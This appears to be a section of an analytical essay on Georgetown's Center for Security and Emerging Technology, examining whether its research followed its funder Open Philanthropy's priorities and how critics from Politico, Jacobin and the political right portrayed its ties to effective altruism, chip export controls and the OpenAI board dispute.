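### Was the early wording deliberate?

Open Philanthropy made one remark on the grant page about how CSET should speak. Alongside its worry about premature regulation, it wrote that CSET was "well-positioned to communicate carefully". It did not ask anyone to avoid talking about extinction, but few claims would create more pressure for hasty regulation than the claim that AI might kill everyone. If CSET's founders avoided talking about extinction on purpose, they may have wanted to prevent a bad law as well as to avoid looking odd.

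They also had reason to expect such talk to fail, since officials had dismissed the AI community's early arguments about China. In 2024, Toner testified that people in policy still often treated AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy". Someone who shared the funder's fears and knew this would naturally have chosen other words. But this evidence is circumstantial, and it applies only to those at CSET who had those fears.

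The alternative explanation is that officials had few other questions to ask about early AI. Gregory Allen, who had directed strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the 2023 Senate hearing that the AI of roughly 2012 to 2022 consisted of systems for particular tasks. A system trained on satellite images to find military vehicles could do nothing else. An official thinking of buying it needed to know how often it was wrong and whether an enemy could fool it. It had no long-term goals for the official to consider. Later systems learned from much of the internet and would give advice on anything from medicine to designing a nuclear submarine, and it became normal to ask what they might do next.

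Allen's account supports Toner's remark that grounded work on advanced systems has only recently become possible, and the dates are consistent with it. CSET held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced AI in July 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and Murdick and Toner later testified before the Senate. But ChatGPT also made the subject respectable in Washington, so CSET would have started at about the same time if it had been waiting for a better moment to discuss extinction.

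The three directors' records are more informative than the dates. Matheny had published a paper on human extinction 12 years before CSET opened, so he was already concerned about it and knew how to discuss it. At the launch he spoke only of benefits, hazards and new risks. An announcement leaves little room for detail, but it seems likely that he chose some of his words to suit the audience. Toner came from the funder's AI program and discussed extinction readily once senators were asking about it, so she may have said less in the early years than she believed. Murdick had an equally receptive audience in 2023 and told it there was still time, which suggests that his security language accurately described what he thought mattered most.

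## Whether the research followed the funder's priorities

CSET's leaders chose their words partly to suit officials, so the center's research is a better guide to its priorities than its vocabulary. If CSET quietly served Open Philanthropy's purposes, it would be expected to have put much of its effort into catastrophic risk and published little that the funder would have disliked. In its annual report for 2023, CSET described its approach as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives".

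### What CSET studies

CSET sorts the research on its website into ten areas, none of which has catastrophic risk as its main subject. Six are biotechnology, cybersecurity and AI, data, regions, supply chains, and workforce. Applications covers the use of AI by the military and other security agencies, Compete covers trade and innovation policy, and Peer Watch covers how China and other countries acquire technology. Assessment, which covers testing, standards and accidents, comes closest to Open Philanthropy's concerns.

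CSET's 2023 annual report gives totals by type of publication but not by area. The table below counts the 20 reports, explainers and articles on CSET's website that are linked from that report. Each is listed under one subject, based on its title and CSET's description. The count excludes translations, testimony, articles in other outlets and posts marking heritage months.

| Subject | Works | Example |
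|---|---|---|
| Chips, trade and investment, mostly concerning China | 5 | American investment in Chinese AI companies |
| Biotechnology and pandemics | 4 | Research that makes pathogens more dangerous |
| Cybersecurity and disinformation | 3 | Automated propaganda |
| What drives progress in AI | 3 | Limits on computing power |
| Technology in war | 2 | AI purchases by the American and Chinese militaries |
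| AI regulation and harm | 2 | A way to classify harm from AI |
| Risks from the most advanced AI | 1 | The 2023 workshop with Google DeepMind |
| **Total** | **20** | |

Only one of the 20 works was mainly about the most advanced AI. Seven fit the funder's priorities if works on pandemics and on AI regulation and harm also count, but that definition is generous, since it includes a paper on American vaccine manufacturing.

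The count is rough because CSET picked these works to advertise itself, some were several years old, and it published more than 100 items in 2023 alone. The table has no row for workforce research because CSET linked to none of that team's papers, although two of the research profiles in the annual report were about the team's work.

Testimony is a useful check because committees choose the subjects of hearings. In 2023, CSET researchers gave seven statements to Congress or its advisory commission on China. Three were about China, one was about North Korea's illicit income from IT work, and three were about AI. Two of the AI statements were for hearings on innovation and competitiveness. Only Murdick's, to the emerging-threats subcommittee, was mainly about danger.

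Most of CSET's larger projects are ordinary work for a security think tank. Its chip researchers looked for ways to secure American supplies and limit China's. Its workforce team studies immigration and AI education, and one analyst's research informed a bill on AI literacy. CSET has also translated documents such as China's 14th Five-Year Plan into English, and its data team runs public tools, including a map of scientific research.

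### Grants for technical safety research

Foundational Research Grants is the CSET program that best fits Open Philanthropy's aims. CSET's own staff do most of its research, but this program pays technical teams elsewhere to study questions that bear on AI and national security "over the long term". Toner directs the program, and CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* page lists nine recipients.

| Recipient | Subject |
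|---|---|
| Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford | Progress and prospects in making AI reliable |
| Python Software Foundation | Reporting security incidents in a software library |
| OpenMined | Support for the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes |
| Center for AI Safety | Measuring and reducing deception by AI |
| Peter Henderson, Princeton | Safety of different ways to release a model |
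| Tim G. J. Rudner, New York University | Measuring uncertainty in large language models |
| Percy Liang and Daniel Ho, Stanford | What access auditors need to advanced models |
| Partnership on AI | Monitoring AI agents after their release |
| Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett, UC Berkeley | Thresholds for intolerable risk from advanced AI |

Seven of the nine grants concern the reliability or oversight of advanced AI, and an AI safety funder could have made any of them. The clearest exception is the Python grant, which funded better handling of malware on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of code. This is useful cybersecurity work, but it has no special connection to catastrophe. PyPI (2023) explained that people had been reporting malicious packages by email and that administrators sorted the messages by hand.

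CSET doesn't publish the size of individual grants. In 2023 and 2024 it offered up to $750,000 per project. If all nine recipients had received that much, the total would be $6.75 million, or about 7% of the $101.92 million that Open Philanthropy's AI program gave the center. The actual total is probably lower, because CSET also invited requests for much smaller sums in 2024.

CSET also does not say where the money came from. Open Philanthropy is the most likely source, since it was by far the largest donor and had given its general support particularly for work on security and AI. The timing also fits, because CSET's 2023 call for proposals required projects to end by December 2025, the year Open Philanthropy's funding was due to run out. But this may be a coincidence, since the 2024 call had no such deadline.

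CSET's 2023 *Call for research ideas* was about "assurance", which CSET defined as producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers knew how to do this for traditional software and for autonomous machines that perform a set task in a set environment, but they had no established method for large AI models that people use for almost anything. CSET wanted to know whether and how soon a method was likely to appear, so that officials could judge whether to expect such models in settings where failure might kill someone.

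This was very close to what Open Philanthropy wanted. In 2020 Muehlhauser had named better methods for gaining "high assurance in advanced AI systems" as a goal it supported, and cited its funding for work by Andrew Lohn. CSET suggested that applicants might build on a 2020 paper by Lohn, who was by then a senior fellow at CSET. The paper was apparently the same work that Open Philanthropy had funded.

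CSET left the answer open, though, which suggests that it wanted more than support for its fears. It said it would consider proposals arguing that the gap between small and large systems would persist, that familiar techniques would soon close it, or that there was no gap. It was less interested in proposals to improve a score on an existing safety test.

The vocabulary is more suggestive. If CSET were keeping a strategic distance, its work on catastrophic risk should appear under other names, and here it almost did. A notice on the EA Forum, *Less than $750k grants for general purpose AI assurance*, described the funding as "AI Safety / AI Assurance research grants", while CSET's own title mentioned only assurance. But assurance is also the usual engineering term, and CSET explained in the call that it meant evidence of safety. CSET also listed the Center for AI Safety among the recipients,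 which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide an interest in AI safety.

In 2024 CSET's *Call for Research Ideas* asked for better ways to decide how to release the most advanced models. It noted that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were working out their answers privately. CSET wanted tools that outsiders could use to hold the companies accountable, such as methods of assessing risk before release and monitoring use afterward. Since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, the call is some evidence against the suspicion that the funder's money protected the leading companies. CSET has since opened a third call, on the risks of models that companies use internally.

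### Accidents and harm

Accidents were a large part of Open Philanthropy's case for CSET, and the center's Assessment team studies them. In 2023 two of its researchers, Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase, proposed a framework for defining, tracking and classifying harm from AI. CSET said AI systems were already hurting people, but nobody had a good measure of how often or how badly. A consistent record of real cases would help the government decide what to regulate.

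The method suits the center's preference for data and would work well for failures that happen often. It would help less with the accidents that most worried the funder, which are rare and might come from systems nobody has built yet. For example, even excellent records of chatbot errors could reveal very little about the chance of an accidental war.

CSET looked further ahead in its work on misuse. In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, its researchers held a workshop with OpenAI and Stanford on how language models might automate disinformation. They warned less about AI and biological weapons, the subject on which Murdick had reassured senators. CSET said its experts had "challenged commonly held beliefs" about the danger and recommended stronger versions of existing policies. Open Philanthropy had a biosecurity program, so CSET was willing to question popular fears even on a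 subject its funder cared about.

### "AI and Compute"

CSET's work on computing power, or "compute", departed further from what a worried funder might expect. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long developers could keep increasing the compute they used to train their largest models. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that this amount doubled about every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. At the faster rate, it grows more than elevenfold each year (2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5).

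Lohn and Musser worked out what it would cost to continue. They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations per second, which would take an ordinary laptop about a year. On Google's specialized chips, it cost about $450. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had needed 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about $1.65 million at that price.

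The trend implied that by the end of 2021 the largest model would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million to train. On the same trend, training the largest model would cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026.

Cheaper chips would barely delay this. If a dollar buys twice as many calculations every two years, the price of a given amount of compute falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year. But the amount needed rises by a factor of 11.5 a year, so the total cost still grows about eightfold and passes US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026.

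There were physical limits too. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every chip in those centers for three years. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, that point would come only a year later. The largest models were also too big for a single chip, so developers had to split each one across many chips, which lost time passing results to one another.

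Lohn and Musser concluded that growth in the computing power used for AI would slow within two or three years at the latest and might already have slowed. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and on systems designed for particular problems, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's chips. They therefore advised the government to educate and attract talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on hardware.

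Open Philanthropy had good reason to want the question answered, because research on how AI might develop was first on Muehlhauser's list of what it funded. The answer was less convenient, because if compute had been the main cause of progress and its growth was about to slow, transformative AI was probably further off and preparing for it was less urgent.

But Lohn already had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had made two grants for his work in 2020, one of them through RAND. It had also funded the MIT researcher Neil Thompson, whom Lohn and Musser thanked for his comments. Lohn and Musser both worked in CSET's CyberAI program, which had separate funding from the Hewlett Foundation, so Open Philanthropy may not have paid for all of their time on the paper.

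Lohn and Musser's literal forecast held up. In its later *Summary of Scaling AI*, CSET reported that the computing power behind the largest models had climbed steeply through most of the 2010s and more slowly in the 2020s. The increases in the 2020s were still very large. Lohn and Musser had thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion to train one model. AI companies now spend similar sums on single data centers, though they use each center for more than one model.

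Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build and that the largest sites, at $10 billion to $30 billion, take two to three. It expects these delays to slow the growth of compute. The obstacles Lohn and Musser described were therefore real, but companies got further before meeting them than a reader in 2022 might have expected.

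Others had become much more confident by 2024. In March, CNAS (2024) projected that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, could reach about a million times the amount used to train GPT-4. It projected that private companies could pay for all of this without a breakthrough in chipmaking. CNAS had also received grants from Open Philanthropy, which was therefore funding both sides of the argument.

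In their 2022 paper, Lohn and Musser predicted that one extraordinary rate of growth would end and that algorithms would play a larger role. Both predictions held up fairly well. They did not predict that AI itself would soon stall, a forecast that would have been badly wrong because capabilities have advanced quickly ever since.

### "The Main Resource Is the Human"

Musser, Lohn and three colleagues extended the argument in April 2023 with *The Main Resource Is the Human*, a survey of AI researchers. Two of those colleagues later led a conference paper on the same data, as CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* materials show, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

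*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey for which the team identified about 27,000 authors at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and about 3,900 people in AI jobs in industry. Most of the survey took place in June 2022. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and about two-thirds of the people who finished it worked in universities.

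The researchers first asked respondents what had mattered to their most significant project. Specialized knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to 90%, and large amounts of compute to 52%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people will say that skill was unimportant to their best work. Their answers about spending were more revealing. If their project budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute.

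Respondents also judged what had driven progress in the whole field over the past decade, and what would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agreed for the past decade | Strongly agreed for the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

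These answers fit the title of the 2023 report less neatly. Compute came first among the drivers of progress over the past decade, and only about a third of respondents strongly agreed that more researchers would drive progress in the next decade. Respondents seem to have thought the field needed better ideas more than extra people.

The larger difficulty is that a survey of all AI researchers is much better evidence about what limits the typical project than about the few companies building the largest models. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough of it, and more of them wanted to spend new money on it. They were a minority of the field, but the systems that could cause a catastrophe were most likely to come from people like them.

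CSET drew its conclusion mainly for officials. In the report's executive summary, CSET wrote that compute could not be "an all-purpose lever for promoting AI progress", and that restricting compute abroad might hold back some kinds of research more than others. It repeated the point at a public event the next month. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* said that a growing body of the center's research cast doubt on whether compute was the lever "that many policymakers wish it were".

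This was awkward for people who hoped to reduce catastrophic risk by controlling hardware, such as Alstott of RAND. It also did not fit well with CSET's own studies of chip supply, which Muehlhauser had praised. Murdick nevertheless counted the compute research among the year's achievements. He said in the annual report that CSET had brought evidence to policy discussions that "can drift toward groupthink", and named compute and AI governance as examples.

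Other CSET researchers disagreed with the doubters, or at least stressed the opposite point. Krystal Jackson, Karson Elmgren and Jacob Feldgoise wrote an article, listed on CSET's website, that treated computing power as a key factor in AI progress. They wrote it with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher whose work Muehlhauser had cited in describing the scenarios of concern to his program. CSET had no house view, so its researchers could question a favorite idea of the AI safety community or write with a member of that community.

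Musser was not hostile to the funder's aims. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, he used the survey to argue for more government support for AI safety research. He cited an estimate that safety made up only 2% of AI research. He wrote that companies were neglecting this work in their rush to release language models, and that it did not always need much compute. Although he disagreed with many people in AI safety about hardware, he agreed with them that there was too little safety research.

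Musser's other main argument has held up less well. He warned officials against designing policy around "a few important but anomalous language models". That was a sensible description of the field at the time of the survey, months before ChatGPT's release. Such models have since become the center of AI research and policy, and the heavy users of compute, a minority in 2022, now look like the respondents who mattered most.

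### Helping the military adopt AI

Open Philanthropy had warned against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority, yet one of CSET's research areas is partly meant to help the American military use new technology. In a September 2026 job notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, CSET sought someone who could judge what AI can do in real operations and what the armed forces need for its "effective adoption".

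*Outpaced*, published in August 2026, is a good test of whether such work conflicts with the warning. In it, Katherine Carroll studied the Authorization to Operate, the formal approval that federal agencies give to software systems. She argued that the United States leads the world in software and AI, but that its military does not automatically share the advantage because approval is slow and repetitive. She asked why more than a decade of reform had not fixed the delays, and traced them to the laws behind the process, how agencies govern it, and the competing interests of the people involved.

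Faster approval looks dangerous on Danzig's argument about accidents, because it puts more complex and novel systems into use sooner. A slow process at least gives people time to find faults.

But slow authorization can cause accidents too. CSET quoted a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software. Fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf" waiting for authorization. The authorization is also mainly a check on cybersecurity, so a system could pass it and still mistake a school bus for a military truck. Whether Carroll's reforms would make accidents more likely depends on whether agencies cut duplicated paperwork or real tests.

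CSET's agenda therefore conflicts only partly with the funder's warning. Open Philanthropy objected to pursuing superiority while ignoring accidents, but it never asked the United States to stop improving its weapons. CSET's military team also studies human judgment and control over AI, which Danzig would recognize as part of the problem. Still, *Outpaced* starts from the premise that the United States has a lead its military is failing to use, which is much closer to the Pentagon's view than to Open Philanthropy's in 2019.

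*Outpaced* is weak evidence of independence because it appeared the year after the funder's main grants were due to end. The annual report for 2023 is better evidence because Open Philanthropy was then supplying most of CSET's money. CSET was already asking how the government could "make effective use" of AI, almost the same words as in the 2026 notice. By 2026, though, the new research lead was expected to help with proposals and meet current and prospective funders, which had been less pressing when CSET had large general support grants.

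### Why the same agenda can serve two purposes

CSET's work on chip export controls shows how little a research topic can reveal about motive. After the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, CSET researchers examined whether Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through cloud services, and what existing law allowed the government to do about it. That research could be useful both to an official who wanted the United States to stay ahead and to someone who feared an AI catastrophe and hoped fewer countries would build the most powerful systems.

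The two would not always agree, because controls might also convince China that it was in a race and had to hurry. But someone who opposed the controls for that reason could still want the same facts.

Comparing CSET's research with Open Philanthropy's priorities also can't show whether CSET followed them, because the priorities were so broad. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for work on immediate issues, including competition between great powers, if it might improve the outcome of transformative AI. Nearly any security paper can meet that standard, and almost everything in CSET's portfolio does, including most of the work on China.

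Open Philanthropy could benefit even from findings it didn't welcome. An official who had seen CSET question the importance of compute had more reason to trust it on AI accidents. Open Philanthropy also worried about supporting policies that might do harm, so it would want to know whether restricting compute worked before encouraging it. The compute studies are therefore strong evidence that CSET didn't take instructions about its conclusions, but weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't get what it wanted.

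A comparison with similar centers that had other funders would help, but Open Philanthropy also funded CNAS and RAND, two of the most obvious candidates. The best available comparison is between CSET's own analysts and the outside researchers it supported. The analysts wrote mostly about China, chips, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the military, and some doubted ideas popular in AI safety. Outside researchers did most of the work closest to the founding grant's purpose, through a program run by a former Open Philanthropy analyst.

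## What critics said of the funding tie, and how CSET answered

CSET published little about human extinction, so critics who connected it with effective altruism mostly cited its funding and its people. Their conclusions differed widely. Politico placed the center in a network that was frightening Congress about an AI apocalypse, while a writer for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* accused it of pushing the United States into economic conflict with China. By 2026, critics on the right complained that the movement behind its main funder would let China win.

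### Politico and the fear of an AI apocalypse

Bordelon's October 2023 article was mostly about RAND and the Horizon fellows in congressional offices. He also reported that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely", that the center's founding director was a "luminary" among effective altruists, and that its experts had testified to Congress about existential risk.

The academics he interviewed objected to the network as a whole. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also worried that lawmakers who believed advanced AI might kill everyone could require companies to get a government license before developing it. Only a few companies could meet the conditions, so the rule would protect the ones already in the lead. Two of those leaders, OpenAI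 and Anthropic, had ties to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who had handled three of CSET's four grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and the funder's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the rich companies that build them and spare smaller ones. He and Raji could both be right, because a license requirement for the largest models would burden the leading companies first, but a start-up that grew enough to challenge them would then need a license too.

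The article's best evidence of a campaign for licensing concerned RAND. Alstott had shared a detailed proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked those who received it by email to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the proposal was not final. Bordelon reported nothing similar about CSET. He correctly noted that Murdick had testified beside Alstott on AI's long-term risks, but Murdick had been the less alarmed of the two, so the hearing is better evidence that CSET calmed Congress than that it alarmed it.

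"Almost entirely" was a fair description of CSET's funding in 2023. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor. She said the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized real-world harms as well as long-term risks.

CSET's framework for tracking harm from AI, published the same year, supports her point about real-world harms. Her point about discretion doesn't fully answer the criticism, which was more about whom the donor paid than what it told them to write. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described the network's method as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". CSET could have pointed instead to its skeptical research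 on computing power.

Venkatasubramanian also complained that the network's influence was "all kind of hidden". The objection was stronger against the Horizon fellowships than against CSET, whose main donor had been public since the day Georgetown announced the center. One effective altruist who discussed the article online thought Politico had demanded less evidence from the movement's critics than from its defenders, but agreed that the funders' relationship with AI companies deserved discussion.

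Some security specialists denied that the network had fooled anyone. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that the Pentagon had been working on AI safety long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. He said people were wrong to think officials "are somehow being duped". By then Beall ran a company that sold AI education and testing to the government, so he had some interest in flattering his customers, but he said the company took no philanthropic money.

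### "Decoding Intentions" and the OpenAI board

CSET also published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. Toner, a co-author, was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The paper was about costly signals, a term from international relations for words or actions that can't be faked or reversed without a loss. For example, a government's promise to defend an ally is more believable if it stations troops there, because doing so is expensive.

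The paper applied this idea to AI companies. A company loses nothing by saying it cares about safety, but it gives up revenue when it delays a product. According to Orland (2023), the paper contrasted OpenAI's public launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own technology "to avoid stoking the flames of AI hype".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues in an email seen by the New York Times and described by Futurism that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper. He thought it had put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

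His complaint was about Toner's duties as a director, not about effective altruism or CSET's funding. The paper brought her two jobs into conflict, because most companies would want a director to raise such criticism in private, while a university expects its researchers to publish.

In November the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after employees revolted, and Toner left the board. She gave her account in May 2024 (Fortune 2024). She said that after the paper appeared, Altman lied to other directors to try to remove her. But she also said that the four directors who voted to dismiss him had stopped believing him over a number of years. By her account, the paper intensified a dispute that already existed. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

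The dispute brought CSET a new kind of attention. Axios (2023) remarked that a university research center was rarely "in the middle of a Silicon Valley boardroom showdown", and interviewed Murdick about CSET's part in shaping policy. Other coverage emphasized the directors' beliefs. VentureBeat wrote that every director who did not work for OpenAI had ties to effective altruism, and discussed the movement's influence on Washington think tanks. Toner's position at CSET made it easy to include the center in that story, although the paper's central idea came from the study of diplomacy and war.

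The funding raised a problem unrelated to the directors' beliefs. The paper compared OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and favored Anthropic, in which CSET's main donor had invested and where Muehlhauser was a director. There is no evidence that either man asked for the comparison or knew about it in advance. Toner's own formal tie was her seat on OpenAI's board. CSET's internal conflict-of-interest rules were better suited to that seat than to the donor's investments, but a reader could reasonably have wanted to know about both.

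### *Jacobin* and the chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jacob Davis blamed this partly on longtermists, people who think improving the distant future is a key moral priority. He called them "key players" in the decision in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). He thought they feared what would happen if authoritarian governments acquired advanced AI.

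The next year he was more specific about CSET, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by the center, which he called "EA-aligned". He relied mainly on the careers and public statements of people connected with the center.

| Person | Link to CSET | Position on chip controls | Government work |
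|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Urged Congress in September 2020 to seek joint controls with other countries on chipmaking equipment | White House, March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Saif Khan | Former researcher | Argued for controls in several papers and in Senate testimony in March 2021 | National Security Council from April 2021; later the Commerce Department |
| Carrick Flynn | Wrote a paper for CSET | Recommended tighter controls in February 2020 | None cited by Davis |
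| Kevin Wolf | Senior fellow from February 2022 | Praised the new controls to Congress in February 2023 | Commerce Department, 2010 to 2017 |
| Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt | Former researchers | Promoted controls | Commerce Department, as of early 2025 |

These records show that people from CSET recommended chip controls before the government adopted them, and that some then worked in the offices responsible for such policies. Buchanan is another example. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner. CSET says its research on chipmaking equipment influenced several administrations. Davis was therefore right that the center mattered, but his evidence does not establish that it directed the policy.

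Matheny had left the White House about four months before the controls came out. Davis reasoned that advising on them would have been part of his job. That is plausible, since such rules take a long time to prepare, but it does not show what advice he gave. Wolf is a weaker example because he had learned about export controls at the Commerce Department years before CSET existed and had been a fellow at the center for only eight months when the controls appeared.

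Davis acknowledged that many commentators credited ordinary protectionists and China hawks, and the history supports them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) dates the change in American policy to Trump's first term. In 2017 his National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, and a defense law for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. When Trump let Nvidia resume selling some chips to China in 2025, officials from his first administration were among those who protested.

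Chip controls thus had strong supporters who did not need effective altruists to persuade them. CSET probably contributed more to the details of the controls than to the support for them. A government that wants to slow Chinese chipmaking has to know which machines China cannot make or buy elsewhere, and CSET had spent years studying that.

Davis also saw CSET's influence in the wording of the rule. But the passage he quoted was about supercomputers that China used to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, analyze battlefields and monitor its citizens. A Pentagon official who had never heard of longtermism could have written it, and it did not mention humans losing control of AI.

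Davis returned to the subject in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, an essay written in February 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He was more careful this time about where the controls had come from, writing that a group incubated by CSET "seem" to have been their main advocates. But he also suggested, with less care, that the group probably had unlisted members in government, and mentioned a Homeland Security board on AI that did not name its personnel on its web page. The lack of a list is not evidence either way about whether anyone from CSET was on the board.

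Davis mainly argued that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's R1 competed with American models on several tests, reportedly after training with about a tenth of the computing power. He thought the controls had pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient algorithms, and that CSET's alumni had "bet on the wrong horse" by putting compute first. According to Phenomenal World, the House committee on China instead credited restricted Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had bought through intermediaries in Singapore. If the committee is right, R1 is as much evidence of weak enforcement as of clever algorithms.

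Davis knew that not everyone at CSET agreed with its alumni in government. He quoted Jack Corrigan, a CSET analyst who had warned in December 2024 that backing only the systems that used the most computing power could let China surprise the United States. Davis called this dissent belated and accused the center of "disingenuous hedging" for presenting Corrigan as its spokesman after R1 came out.

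The dates do not support that accusation. In 2022, before the October controls, Lohn and Musser questioned how long compute could keep driving progress. CSET's survey of AI researchers followed in April 2023. CSET's Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise also discussed the new controls with Charles Kupchan for *Foreign Affairs*, in "The Limits of the China Chip Ban."

However, the people Davis found in government were the ones who had favored export controls. A center with no house view can publish both sides of the argument, but an administration that has already decided to restrict exports will hire only people who agree. CSET's influence on policy may therefore have been more hawkish than its research as a whole.

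*Jacobin* illustrated the 2024 article with a photograph of Anna Puglisi testifying for CSET, using her to represent the center's hostility to China. Puglisi later said that at the time she was fighting the center for not being tough enough.

### What effective altruists made of the China charge

Effective altruists discussed Davis's first article, and some accepted part of it. One reader rejected his claims that the controls had devastated supply chains and failed to hold China back, but agreed that CSET had contributed a great deal to the controls and that they had increased tension with China. The reader thought that whether this was good or bad probably depended on how dangerous AI was.

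Others argued about whom Davis had counted as a longtermist. He included Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who led a national commission on AI, partly because Schmidt had expressed concern about AI's dangers. Several readers objected that many people who worry about AI are not longtermists. Davis's treatment of CSET has a similar weakness. Effective altruists at the center supported chip controls, but so did people like Wolf, whose views had a much simpler explanation.

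The subject came up again after a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. One participant had heard that many policy specialists close to Open Philanthropy were hawkish about China, but he gave this about even odds of being true. Another remembered CSET as strongly opposed to escalation. This person said that CSET's researchers under Matheny had disproved exaggerated claims about Chinese progress in AI, and that effective altruists had helped because they thought false fears in the security agencies made an arms race more likely. But the person conceded that CSET's work on export controls was harder to defend as a way of reducing tension.

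Much of the disagreement was about what counts as racing. If the United States were going to build a dangerous AI system in 2035 and China in 2037, export controls that delayed China until 2040 would extend the American lead from two years to five. American investment that moved the American date up to 2032 would also produce a five-year lead, but everyone would have three fewer years to make the system safe. A person who feared AI could therefore support the controls and oppose the investment. The example assumes that China would not respond by working harder, but the critics expected that it would.

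These were recollections and rumors from people who mostly sympathized with the movement, so they cannot establish what CSET did. The published record partly supports the more favorable account, since Toner was still arguing in 2024 that Chinese developers were not about to overtake American ones. One participant skimmed two statements from CSET witnesses to the commission and thought neither clearly supported or opposed an arms race.

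Another participant suggested that working in Washington had changed effective altruists. Telling officials that AI would be extremely powerful but that there was no hurry to beat China put them at a disadvantage, so people in policy jobs gradually adopted a harder line. This was also speculation, but it could explain hawkish work from CSET without instructions from a donor or a secret plan.

### Attacks from the right and from industry

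Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, told VentureBeat that language models posed no existential threat and that effective altruism hardly seemed to exist beyond its focus on AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that activists had manufactured the public's distrust of the technology. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced funding for hundreds of groups to a few donors. She estimated that these donors, including Moskovitz, had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025).

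The Washington Examiner made a similar argument against CSET in April 2026, citing documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents showed that Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. The newspaper noted that Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million by 2021, that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic that year, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls Buchanan had worked on.

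The documents weaken the suggestion that a donor bought a place in government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Anthropic's request came in 2025, more than two years after the controls, and shows only that the company liked the policy. Buchanan said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

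The newspaper acknowledged that a tie to CSET did not mean the center or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions. But it noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them, which still gives the wealthy more say in policy. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He could no longer profit from the stake personally, though the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

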